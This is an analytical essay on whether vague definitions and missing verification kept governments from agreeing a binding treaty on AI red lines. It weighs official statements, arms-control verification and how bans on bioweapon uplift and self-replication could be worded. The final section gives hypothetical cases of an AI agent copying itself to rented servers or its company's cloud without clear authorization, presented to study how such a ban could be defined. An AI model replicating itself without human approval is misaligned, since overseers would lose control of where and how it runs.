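# Whether undefined terms and missing verification prevented a binding treaty on AI red lines

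## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of artificial intelligence that its supporters consider unacceptable under any circumstances. Candidates include letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and building a system that can copy itself without human permission. By December 2026, many governments had endorsed general principles and some had banned a few such uses or behaviours at home, but no binding international agreement prohibited them.

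A common explanation for the lack of a binding treaty on AI red lines is that nobody can yet write the prohibitions precisely enough or check whether other countries comply with them. If that is right, funding work on definitions and monitoring would bring a treaty closer, but it would do little if governments refused for other reasons.

### Uses, behaviours and binding force

A use prohibition limits what people or states may do with an AI system, while a behaviour prohibition limits what the system itself may do or be able to do. A September 2025 post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, illustrates the difference with surveillance. Under a use prohibition, the system may be able to track people in public places, but the law forbids anyone to use it that way. Under a behaviour prohibition, the developer must build a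 system that will not track people even when a user orders it to or tries to trick it. This shifts the burden from the user to the developer, who must comply before release.

The distinction between prohibited uses and prohibited behaviours is not always clear. The organisers of the main campaign for red lines count a ban on deploying systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction as a behaviour prohibition, although companies and states do the deploying. In a treaty, the distinction would matter mostly for inspection, since an inspector would have to examine conduct to check a ban on a use, but the properties of software to check a ban on a behaviour.

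A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. Vague wording does little harm in a political declaration, which only records what governments intend and which they can ignore without breaking any law. For example, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for prohibiting social scoring and mass surveillance by AI, but each can still decide for itself what counts as mass surveillance.

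### What the Global Call asked for

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* opened on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. Two civil-society groups run the campaign, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, and its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It urges governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It asks for lines that are "clear and verifiable", so it already raises both supposed obstacles, definitions and verification. The English text doesn't specify the agreement's legal form, but the French version, the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, asks for a political agreement, which is weaker than a treaty.

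The organisers also proposed steps towards a treaty. Willing states would promote the idea in the G7, the G20 and BRICS, and a new UN scientific panel would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. States could endorse a first set at the AI summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could define a fuller set in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of states would launch negotiations for a binding treaty through a ministerial statement. Any treaty would include a list of prohibitions, auditable verification and an independent oversight body.

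If that plan had fully succeeded, treaty negotiations would have started by December 2026, but there would not yet be a treaty. Fifteen months is a short time to produce a new treaty, so the lack of a finished text needs no special explanation. The leading AI powers' reluctance to commit even to negotiations still has to be explained.

By then there were only weaker agreements and proposals. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds the states that join it, but it sets general duties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the campaigners themselves describe it as essentially technology-neutral. The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions for two more years but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree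 to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Earlier that month in Paris, governments and seven companies had backed independent assessments and incident reporting, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. The United States and China had a dialogue, and the US had proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes. On 24 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

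### Who makes the claim

The strongest form of the claim is that governments did not agree to binding red lines because the lines could not be defined and compliance could not be checked, and that they would have agreed if both had been possible. Few people say this outright.

The OECD.AI post names two core challenges in putting red lines into practice. The first is defining a red line precisely enough to test whether a system will cross it. This often means marking what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. "Power-seeking" by an AI system is hard to define, since a persuasive answer, or gathering computing power for a harmless goal, might or might not count. The second challenge is compliance and oversight. The post considers whether developers can prove that their systems will stay within a line and concludes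 that, for many current language models, "probably they cannot", because the models' workings are opaque and imitating human behaviour does not make a model safe.

The post discusses what would make red lines work, and never claims that undefined terms or missing verification stopped governments from agreeing on them. It argues almost the reverse, that regulators should first set the required level of safety and leave developers to find a way to meet it, as happens with nuclear power plants.

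The compliance problem in the post also differs from the diplomats' problem because it concerns what a developer can prove to a regulator. In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement comply with it. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), accordingly defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. One problem can be solvable when the other is not. For example, a company may be unable to prove that its model would never help with a bioweapon, while foreign inspectors could establish fairly easily that a data centre is idle.

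The Oxford report comes nearer to a causal claim, stating that the political feasibility of agreements "can hinge on" their verifiability, which allows for agreements that hinge on something else. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, are similarly careful and write that verification could expand the scope for cooperation. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *If you can't trust then verify*, makes a stronger claim. It describes the American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, and concludes that the two sides kept a treaty without trust "precisely because we could verify". This explains why one treaty lasted, but it leaves open whether the lack of such inspectors explains why another never began.

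The bluntest version of the claim comes from David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump. In September 2026 he argued on Fox News that, unlike with the Soviet Union, it would be impossible to check whether China honoured any AI commitment. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify." Here someone close to the decision makes the causal claim, but with two limits. Sacks was arguing against a slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, which would require giving up far more than most red lines would, and he did not complain about definitions. Nobody seems to have argued as plainly that undefined terms were the obstacle, and at least one prominent figure thinks the drafting is easy. ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that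 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a US-China deal as "like a one-page document".

Others blame a different cause or deny that verification is missing. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, blame the political economy of AI. They argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home if it chooses, and that better-designed summits or clearer principles will not change that. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that governments can already constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

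### How each obstacle would block a treaty

Suppose a draft treaty bans AI systems that "unduly" increase their own power and influence. A defence ministry cannot tell whether the ban covers its logistics software, which acquires computing time on its own. Its lawyers have to assume that rivals will interpret the term broadly when judging others and narrowly when judging themselves, so the ministry advises the government not to sign. Alternatively, the government signs because the wording is loose enough to permit everything it already does, and the treaty does not constrain it.

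This chain holds only if the government is acting on uncertainty about the meaning. A government that knows exactly what it would lose, and wants to keep it, will refuse a precise text faster than a vague one. Definitions also can't settle a dispute over a word when the dispute isn't about its meaning. For example, Renata Dwan, who worked on the UN's Global Digital Compact, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had asked whether talk of AI "safety" was a way to deny them the technology.

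The other chain runs through fear of cheating, since a state that holds back while its rival secretly carries on falls behind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) starts from the risk that some actors may see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint is rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Kelly and Feng (2026) reported in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* that Trump's advisers reason similarly, fearing that China might make a promise, "flake out", and use the time to overtake the United States.

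A small calculation brings out what the argument depends on. Let *R* be the value to a state of both sides holding back, *P* the value of both racing openly, and *S* the value of holding back while the other cheats, with *R* > *P* > *S*. Let *q* be the state's estimate of the chance that the other side cheats unseen. Signing and keeping its word is worth (1 − *q*)*R* + *qS* to the state, and refusing is worth *P*. It gains by signing only if

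*q* < (*R* − *P*) / (*R* − *S*).

With values of 10, 6 and 0, the limit is 40%. Verification helps by lowering *q*, and early warning also makes *S* less bad. But if a government values an open race at least as highly as mutual restraint, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and no inspection can bring *q* below it. A state that expects a lasting, decisive advantage from its lead may be in that position. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on the lessons of arms control, likewise argues that such a leader has no incentive to take part in monitoring.

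How much doubt to tolerate is a political choice. The essay describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a full nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by judging how much uncertainty was acceptable, and neither number came from a seismologist.

### Necessary, sufficient, contributing, pretext

The word "prevented" covers several claims. One is that a binding treaty requires clear terms and verification, so their absence is enough to cause failure. A single counterexample would refute this as a general rule, and the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 without an inspectorate, looks like one.

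A separate claim is that states would have signed a treaty if its terms had been defined and verification had been possible. The biological case does not test this claim. Refuting it requires evidence that something else, such as rivalry or commercial interest, would have stopped them anyway. Missing verification and rivalry may each have been enough to block a treaty. In that case, solving verification would not have produced one in 2026, though it would still need to be solved later.

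A contributing cause makes refusal likelier, delays agreement or weakens the text, but does not settle the outcome alone. A pretext is a stated reason whose removal would not change the position of the state that gives it, even if the reason is true. AI commitments may be as hard to verify as Sacks says, and he might still oppose them if they were easy to verify. In the same week he said of the risks that they "can be managed, and I do not want to stop", in an interview quoted in ANI's *If they can't do it, step aside*. Four months earlier he had cited the 2024 understanding between Washington and Beijing on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons as a success, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. The two positions are compatible, because that understanding required much less of either side than a slowdown would. But they give some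 reason to wonder how much his opposition depended on the difficulty of verification.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell these possibilities apart:

1. Did governments cite the obstacle when they refused?
2. Did states conclude similar treaties although the same obstacle was present?
3. Did red lines that are easier to define or check get further than the others?
4. Did positions move when the obstacle shrank?

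The first test is the weakest because a government can easily cite an obstacle that isn't its real reason for refusing. The stated objection is more credible when the government repeats it in different settings, says what evidence of compliance would satisfy it, and offers to sign if it gets that evidence. A government that attacks the whole idea of international control and never mentions inspection has given little sign that inspection was its problem.

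The second test can disprove the claim that no treaty is possible without clear terms and verification. It is less useful for explaining why there is no binding treaty on AI red lines, because the cases differ in what states had to give up. Governments may accept a ban without inspections if they think the weapon has little military use, but insist on inspectors if it could decide a war.

Comparing one red line with another avoids some of that trouble. The test-ban talks show the pattern to look for, since the 1963 treaty banned other nuclear tests but left out underground ones, the category that needed intrusive inspection. The early evidence on AI is mixed. The OECD.AI post rates autonomous self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking because it involves identifiable actions. Yet the campaign cites a consensus of Chinese and American scientists for a ban on self-replication,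 while for a ban on mass surveillance it can cite a UNESCO recommendation backed by 193 governments. If definition were the main obstacle, one would expect the support for these two bans to be closer to the reverse, but this is weak evidence because a recommendation requires governments to give up so little. A fair comparison also has to account for how much the states that matter would give up under each ban.

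The fourth test is the most telling and the hardest to run. The Oxford team predicts in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investment in verification now can change what is politically possible later, and a before-and-after comparison could test this. But the comparison works only if the government concerned agrees that the obstacle has shrunk. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that open confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to third parties, so a method that needs such access does not remove the obstacle for China, however well it works in the laboratory. Better analysis can also catch more cheating while exposing more secrets, as War on the Rocks points out, and domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance. If a government raises its demands each time they are met, its concern about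 verification may be a pretext, but it may also keep discovering new ways others could cheat.

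## Reasons governments gave for declining binding limits

If undefined terms or missing verification had stopped governments from accepting AI red lines, some of them would probably have said so when they refused. The table below lists nine occasions between February 2025 and September 2026 when the United States, Britain, Russia or China declined a general text on AI or spoke against international control of it. None of the four is recorded as citing verification on any of them. Britain complained about a lack of clarity and Russia about terminology, but neither was objecting to the wording of a ban.

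The table starts in 2025, when the United States and Britain began to refuse texts of a kind they had earlier promoted. The quotations come from official texts where these exist. The American position at the India summit comes from *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), a speech by President Trump's science and technology adviser that the White House published. The British reason comes from a minister's letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). The sources for the Security Council debate of September 2025 are the UN's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript with no official status, and the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, which has cleaner wording of the main American sentence. The other rows rely on press reports. Law Gazette covers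 the American silence in Paris, and Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration* draws on Reuters. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) and MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* cover the UN meetings of September 2026.

| Date | Government | Forum and what it declined | Reason in its own words | Type of reason | Source |
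|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | United States | Paris AI summit: leaders' declaration | None | None given | Law Gazette |
| February 2025 | United Kingdom | Paris AI summit: leaders' declaration | Not "enough practical clarity on global governance"; "harder questions around national security" | Unclear terms | Twycross |
| 24 September 2025 | United States | UN Security Council: control by international bodies | "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" | Sovereignty; innovation or competition | Arms Control Association; UN |
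| 24 September 2025 | Russia | UN Security Council: moving talks on military AI into the Council | "at the very least premature"; other bodies still lack agreed "terminology" | Wrong forum; unclear terms | UN |
| February 2026 | United States | Military AI summit, A Coruña: non-binding principles | None reported | None given | Gamereactor |
| February 2026 | China | Military AI summit, A Coruña: non-binding principles | None reported | None given | Gamereactor |
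| 20 February 2026 | United States | India AI summit: global governance of AI | "We totally reject global governance of AI"; governance "must be local" | Sovereignty; innovation or competition | Kratsios |
| 22 September 2026 | United States | UN General Assembly: a "globalist scheme" to control AI | "I'm not going to stifle growth"; "We're leading now over China by a lot" | Sovereignty; innovation or competition; existing law suffices | The Korea Times; MeriTalk |
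| 23 September 2026 | United States | UN Security Council: new global governance structures | "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" | Sovereignty; innovation or competition; existing law suffices | MeriTalk |

Each row covers one government on one occasion and lists every type of reason it gave while declining. None of the nine rows lists verification, and two list unclear terms. Four list sovereignty and four list innovation or competition, all of them American statements. Three rows list no reason. Six of the nine rows are American, and Kratsios is the speaker in three of those, so they are hardly independent observations. Of the four governments, two raised clarity or terminology and none raised verification.

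The count leaves out many less public refusals, as well as the talks on autonomous weapons, which have a separate record of objections. Only 35 of the more than 80 states at A Coruña endorsed the text there. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions several other countries that had taken part in the earlier AI safety summits but did not sign in Paris. The table omits India and the European Union because both signed in Paris. China also signed, as one of about 60 governments, according to Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact*.

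### Washington's objection to international control

The United States never explained why it refused to sign the declaration in Paris. The best clue is Vice President JD Vance's speech there, in which BusinessCloud quotes him warning that overregulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". RUSI also reports wide speculation that the declaration's language on diversity and inclusivity put the Americans off. Both explanations are guesses, and neither has much to do with definitions or inspection.

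The Security Council debate of September 2025 is better evidence, because the Council heard about the verification problem before the United States spoke. According to the UN transcript, Yoshua Bengio, who opened the debate with the Secretary-General and another researcher, told members that countries which do not trust each other need verifiable agreements, that researchers were working on software and hardware for this, and that some 200 experts had just called for red lines. A government that liked the idea of red lines but doubted they could be monitored could have taken up his point. Slovenia's president came close, saying that nobody can supervise AI systems without transparency and that lack of trust between countries was an obstacle. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, did not mention verification. He argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and could serve tyranny,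 and he listed concern about "so-called existential risk" among the dangers to progress.

AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios went further in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, before the summit's leaders had issued their statement. He advised other governments against joining "international efforts that are either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". On this view, a declaration is symbolic and a treaty is a sacrifice. Defining a treaty's terms and adding inspectors would make it less attractive, because inspections intrude more on a country than loose promises do.

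The same speech shows that the Americans care about clear rules at home. Kratsios named "regulatory certainty and clarity" as one of two main factors limiting American adoption of AI, and he recommended rules for particular uses and sectors. A ban on a particular use is in form a rule of that kind, but he objected to an international body making it.

He also criticised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, five months before its first session was due in Geneva, as one of too many forums with "a general atmosphere of fear". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the yearly meeting as a platform where governments and others discuss safe development, gaps in developing countries' capacity, the compatibility of national rules and the economic effects of AI. A discussion contains no prohibition that a government could find too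 vague or impossible to police, so American opposition to it must have had another cause, perhaps fear of what the discussion might lead to.

By September 2026 the competitive motive was explicit. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. A week earlier, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump treated AI leadership as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed calls for a safety slowdown as overblown or self-serving.

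The Security Council met on AI the next day, and this time a witness made a proposal close to what the red-lines campaign wants. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards and stronger verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Kratsios spoke later in the meeting. He said rapid progress was no reason to constrain AI with "new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that he told other countries to legislate for their own people, as the United States would for its own. In the reported passages, he did not argue that a ban like the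 one Amodei proposed would be too vague or that states could evade it.

Kratsios is also reported to have made one more technical objection. According to *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444 that credits Reuters and a Hungarian agency, he rejected global regulation on the grounds that nobody can effectively regulate a technology that is not yet fully understood. This is a translated paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of what he said. If it is accurate, it comes closer than any other American statement in the table to claiming that red lines cannot yet be defined, and it would raise the count for unclear terms from two rows to three. But the same argument applies to national laws, which Kratsios was encouraging other countries to pass, and this suggests he did not believe that ignorance ruled out regulation.

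### What Britain and Russia found unclear

Britain's complaint about "practical clarity" plausibly came from a government that wanted an agreement but found this one badly drafted. In July 2023 Britain had chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI, where its foreign secretary said such technologies "urgently" needed global governance (Reuters, *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks*, 2023). Five months after Paris, Twycross still wrote that British legislation must fit within a broader global approach to AI security.

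Britain's full complaint was that the Paris declaration lacked practical clarity "on global governance". Britain seems to have meant that the text didn't specify who would do what and included too little about security. The declaration called for "open, inclusive, and ethical" AI but asked nobody to give up a particular use or behaviour, so it contained no ban whose scope could concern government lawyers. Law Gazette understood Britain to find the statement "too wishy-washy", and thought Britain and the United States had declined for opposite reasons.

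The government's complaint also lacked detail. It said it agreed with much of the declaration, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A government with a real drafting problem can usually identify the sentence that causes it, but the letter of July 2025 repeats the February statement almost word for word, without identifying an unclear passage or proposing wording that Britain would have accepted.

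Downing Street's second reason was that the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", and it said the decision was about "our own national interest", according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025). The spokesman denied that the decision was linked to reports that Washington had questioned the wording, which reportedly included references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, which gives the denial some support, since a government anxious to avoid American displeasure over green language would probably not have signed the sustainability agreement. However, Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the British government had promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment and aligning its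 business environment more closely with the American one.

If Britain's stated reason was its real one, it lends some support to the technical explanation, because a vague text lost one signature that a more definite one might have won. But Britain asked for more substance on governance and security, and a list of precise bans would meet only part of that request. Britain also accepted imprecise wording elsewhere. A year later it endorsed the A Coruña principles on military AI, which according to Gamereactor encourage transparency about oversight "where possible", a phrase that leaves governments plenty of discretion. The subject of those principles did at least fit Britain's complaint that the Paris text had neglected security.

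Of the nine statements, only Russia's explicitly mentions terminology. In September 2025 its representative told the Security Council that the specialised bodies, chiefly the group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission, had not reached a common understanding of even basic issues. He argued that the subject should therefore stay in those bodies. He wanted "universal agreements" under UN coordination and did not say that a treaty was impossible. His larger complaint was that Western states are over-represented in the Council and hold AI summits without inviting most developing countries.

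He also objected that talk of "responsible" AI divides applications into good and bad, and asked who would decide which was which. Russia wanted a say in that decision, so a more precise definition written by the same restricted group of Western countries would have been no more acceptable. The group on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so it cannot settle its terms without Russia's agreement. Those talks lack agreed terminology, and governments that are in no hurry can help prolong that.

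### Refusing texts that bound nobody

Four of the refusals in the table concern the Paris declaration and the A Coruña principles, neither of which had legal force or created an inspectorate. In the other five rows, governments rejected an idea or a forum. No draft agreement existed, so there were no clauses that could have been unclear.

That makes missing verification an awkward explanation. In the earlier calculation, a state gained by signing only if it put the chance of unseen cheating below 40%, given values of 10 for mutual restraint (*R*), 6 for an open race (*P*) and 0 for holding back while the other cheats (*S*). Under a non-binding text the state can keep its own options open and hold back only as far as it likes, so being cheated leaves it little worse off than open racing would. If that raises *S* from 0 to 5, the limit rises to

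(10 − 6) / (10 − 5) = 80%.

A government that still refuses binding limits must think cheating almost certain, see little value in mutual restraint, or fear some harm that the formula leaves out. The American statements fit the second possibility best. Officials who regard warnings about existential risk as a danger to progress, and who expect to win the race, may value mutual restraint (*R*) no more than a race without limits (*P*). If so, no amount of monitoring would persuade them to join.

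The formula leaves out what might follow a declaration. Anews reported that Kratsios warned the Council in 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". If governments refuse non-binding texts because they expect binding ones to follow, doubts about verifying a future treaty could already affect their decision on today's declaration. This is a fair objection to the inference, but it applies only if a government is worried about verification specifically. A government worried about drift towards international control would object to a well-verified treaty as well.

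According to Gamereactor, officials at A Coruña worried that if they limited themselves, they might fall behind rivals with fewer constraints. This is close to the fear of cheating, but it also applies to rivals that never signed. Inspections can reveal that a party has broken an agreement, but they can't constrain a country that never joined it. Hesitant governments faced this problem because the United States and China were both outside the text, and the remedy was for those two countries to join. Gamereactor also cited strained relations between Washington and its European allies as a reason for reluctance.

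China signed the text in Paris but declined to sign the one in A Coruña. Both were non-binding and neither provided for inspection, but the Paris text dealt with general principles and the A Coruña text with military use. China may have expected the military principles to affect something it valued, disliked the forum, or been unwilling to commit itself while the United States stayed out. Concern about verification could also weigh more heavily in military matters, so the comparison doesn't rule it out as a reason, but it does show that China will sign an unverifiable text when it thinks the contents are harmless.

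The American position also changed. At the September 2025 debate, the Greek prime minister reminded the Council that the United States had launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In 2024 Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, had chaired a Security Council meeting on AI risks, according to The Korea Times. By February 2026 the United States was refusing non-binding principles on the same subject as its own declaration. The presidency had changed hands in the meantime, while military AI had not become harder to define or inspect. Kratsios credited Vance with turning the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

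Verification could still matter for a binding treaty. Governments demand more assurance when they give up more, and a state that signed the Paris declaration might insist on inspectors before it accepted a legal ban. But the American objections would also grow. If an annual discussion in Geneva or a declaration in Spain already goes too far for reasons of sovereignty and competition, a treaty with an oversight body goes much further. Those objections look sufficient for the United States to reject even a verifiable treaty. This argument doesn't apply to Britain, which said the Paris text offered too little.

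### Technical doubts that officials may not voice

The reasons governments gave in public may have been diplomatic rather than complete. A minister speaking for three minutes at the UN will talk about principles rather than technical problems, even if the minister's advisers had a long list of technical doubts. Some evidence supports this. The worry about cheating existed in Washington in September 2026, although the speeches at the UN that month did not mention it. David Sacks made his argument about trust and verification in a television interview, so it is not listed as a refusal in the table.

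Chinese diplomats' statements also differ from what analysts believe about China's position. Chinese speakers at the Security Council did not mention the objection to opening model weights to outsiders that Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to Beijing. In 2025 China's vice foreign minister called for governance frameworks based on broad consensus and attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", and dpa-AFX reported that in 2026 its ambassador Fu Cong accused certain major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. Both complaints concern access to technology. A country that wants to appear as the champion of global rules has good reason not to announce which inspections it would refuse, so China's silence is weak evidence of its real position. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is"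 even with the attitude of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. But China has not had to say whether it would accept inspectors, because American opposition kept the question from arising.

The reply is harder to apply to the United States. Governments usually prefer technical excuses for diplomatic reasons, since saying that a ban is a good idea but can't yet be verified offends no one and commits them to nothing. Trump instead said that his country was ahead and meant to stay ahead, and his adviser told a meeting of governments that their attempts at common rules were unwelcome. Because these statements were too blunt to be polite excuses, it is more likely that sovereignty and competition were real reasons, even if doubts about cheating also lay behind them.

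Officials might still have had a tactical motive for not mentioning verification. An official who says "we can't check" invites someone to propose a way of checking and then has to respond to it, whereas an objection of principle ends the discussion. But if officials avoided the subject for this reason, they did not want a workable inspection method to be found, so the difficulty of verification was not what stopped them from agreeing to limits.

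Before Xi's visit in September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to The Korea Times. These talks offer a small check on the reasons given above, because they concern what Washington was willing to accept. Such a system depends on honest reporting, but neither government could be sure that the other had disclosed everything, and each would have an incentive to hide its most embarrassing failures. The Americans were apparently prepared to consider it anyway. It would not limit what either side builds or uses, and it involves no international body, so it avoids the objections in the table while leaving the verification problem unsolved. The stakes are also lower than in a ban, because a country that isn't notified of an incident loses some warning, whereas one whose rival secretly breaches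 a ban might lose its lead.

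## How precisely the proposed red lines can be defined

Governments rarely objected that the red lines were undefined, but the objection could still have been fair, and treaty drafters would have had to address it. Some red lines are easier to define than others. A ban on chatbots that pose as humans needs little more than one sentence and some exceptions, but nobody has a workable definition of when an AI system is too persuasive.

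### What a usable definition does

To define a red line, drafters have to identify clear violations and clear non-violations, then shrink the grey area between them. For "power-seeking", *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests, as a starting point, asking whether a system takes an action that leaves it substantially more able to achieve future goals, rather than whether it "unduly" increases its power. An observer can at least look for such an action, but "substantially" is still vague, and drafters might need to list exceptions for harmless actions such as renting extra computing time.

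The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, sets out three criteria for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, violations should cause severe harm that clearly breaches social norms, and the rule should apply consistently across contexts, places and times. Only the first criterion concerns definition. The group admits that some of its own nine examples fall short, since defamation, for instance, means different things in different legal systems.

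What a definition must include also depends on whether the red line bans an act, a capability or an effect. A ban on an act, such as a system copying itself to another computer, needs only a description of the act. A ban on a capability needs a test of what the system could do, with a pass mark. A ban on an effect, such as the manipulation of a population, also needs a way to decide whether the system caused it.

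The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* offers examples but endorses no particular wording, leaving that to talks between scientists and diplomats. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed the subject privately at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the organisers' summary, records where they disagreed.

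### Help with biological or chemical weapons

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests banning the deployment of AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". Taken literally, this would cover any system that teaches chemistry, since chemistry lessons make some weapons slightly easier to build. Chinese and Western scientists proposed a higher threshold in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Under their wording, no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design such weapons. Read narrowly, this wording does not cover help with producing them.

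A system that guides a beginner through making a known pathogen, correcting mistakes along the way, crosses any version of this red line, while one that only explains to a student how vaccines work does not. A researcher's question about why a virus culture keeps dying is harder to classify. The answer is the same whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon, so a treaty can't simply list forbidden answers. The World Economic Forum group makes a similar point, conceding that this red line is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

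OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, specifies both the user and the baseline for its "High" threshold. A model crosses the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help must go beyond what tools available in 2021 provided. Without a fixed year, a series of models could each add a little to what was already available, and none would cross the threshold.

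There is still a grey area. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU laws, puts a model that troubleshoots common failures in the lowest of three tiers and one that enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting" in the next. Two competent biologists could easily disagree about which tier a given model belongs in.

Researchers measure this kind of help as uplift:

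*U* = (success rate with AI) / (success rate without AI).

In a randomized laboratory trial with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues (2026) estimated an uplift of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a treaty banned any model with an uplift of 2 or more, both sides in a dispute could cite this trial, because the interval includes both 2 and 1, which would mean the AI gave no help. If the estimate stayed at 1.4 and the interval narrowed with the square root of the number of participants, as intervals usually do, a trial would need roughly 550 people to exclude both values. That would be expensive, but a government could pay for it. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence of how much later ones help.

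This red line is clear in extreme cases, and drafters could narrow the uncertain middle by specifying how much uplift counts, for what type of user and against which baseline year. Some participants in London thought it would be quicker for courts to extend to AI the bans that states have already agreed in the biological and chemical weapons conventions. According to The Future Society, the participants also wanted experts to translate their knowledge into terms that AI developers can use. The only significant hurdle they identified for this line was geopolitical competition, including the strategic value of the weapons themselves.

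### Self-replication

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* combines two proposed bans in one sentence, covering systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The two are easier to define separately because replication is an event, while improvement is a matter of degree.

A system has clearly replicated if it copies itself to a rented server without anyone's approval and starts running there, but not if an engineer starts a hundred more copies of it to meet demand. The classification is harder when a company tells an agent to finish a large job quickly and the agent starts ten copies of itself in the company's own cloud account, because the instruction may or may not have authorized the copies. A treaty could settle this by requiring a person to approve in advance how many copies may run and where. IDAIS would require human "approval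 and assistance", so a system that had permission but did all the copying itself would still break the rule. IDAIS also counts creating new systems of similar or greater ability as replication.

"Capable" is harder to define than "authorization". Any agent that can copy files and rent a server can already do part of what self-replication requires, and drafters would have to decide how much more it must be able to do to count as capable. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaign's two lead organisers, wrote on the forum LessWrong that a paper had shown self-replication was possible in principle, but that the systems of the time could not do it at full scale on the internet.

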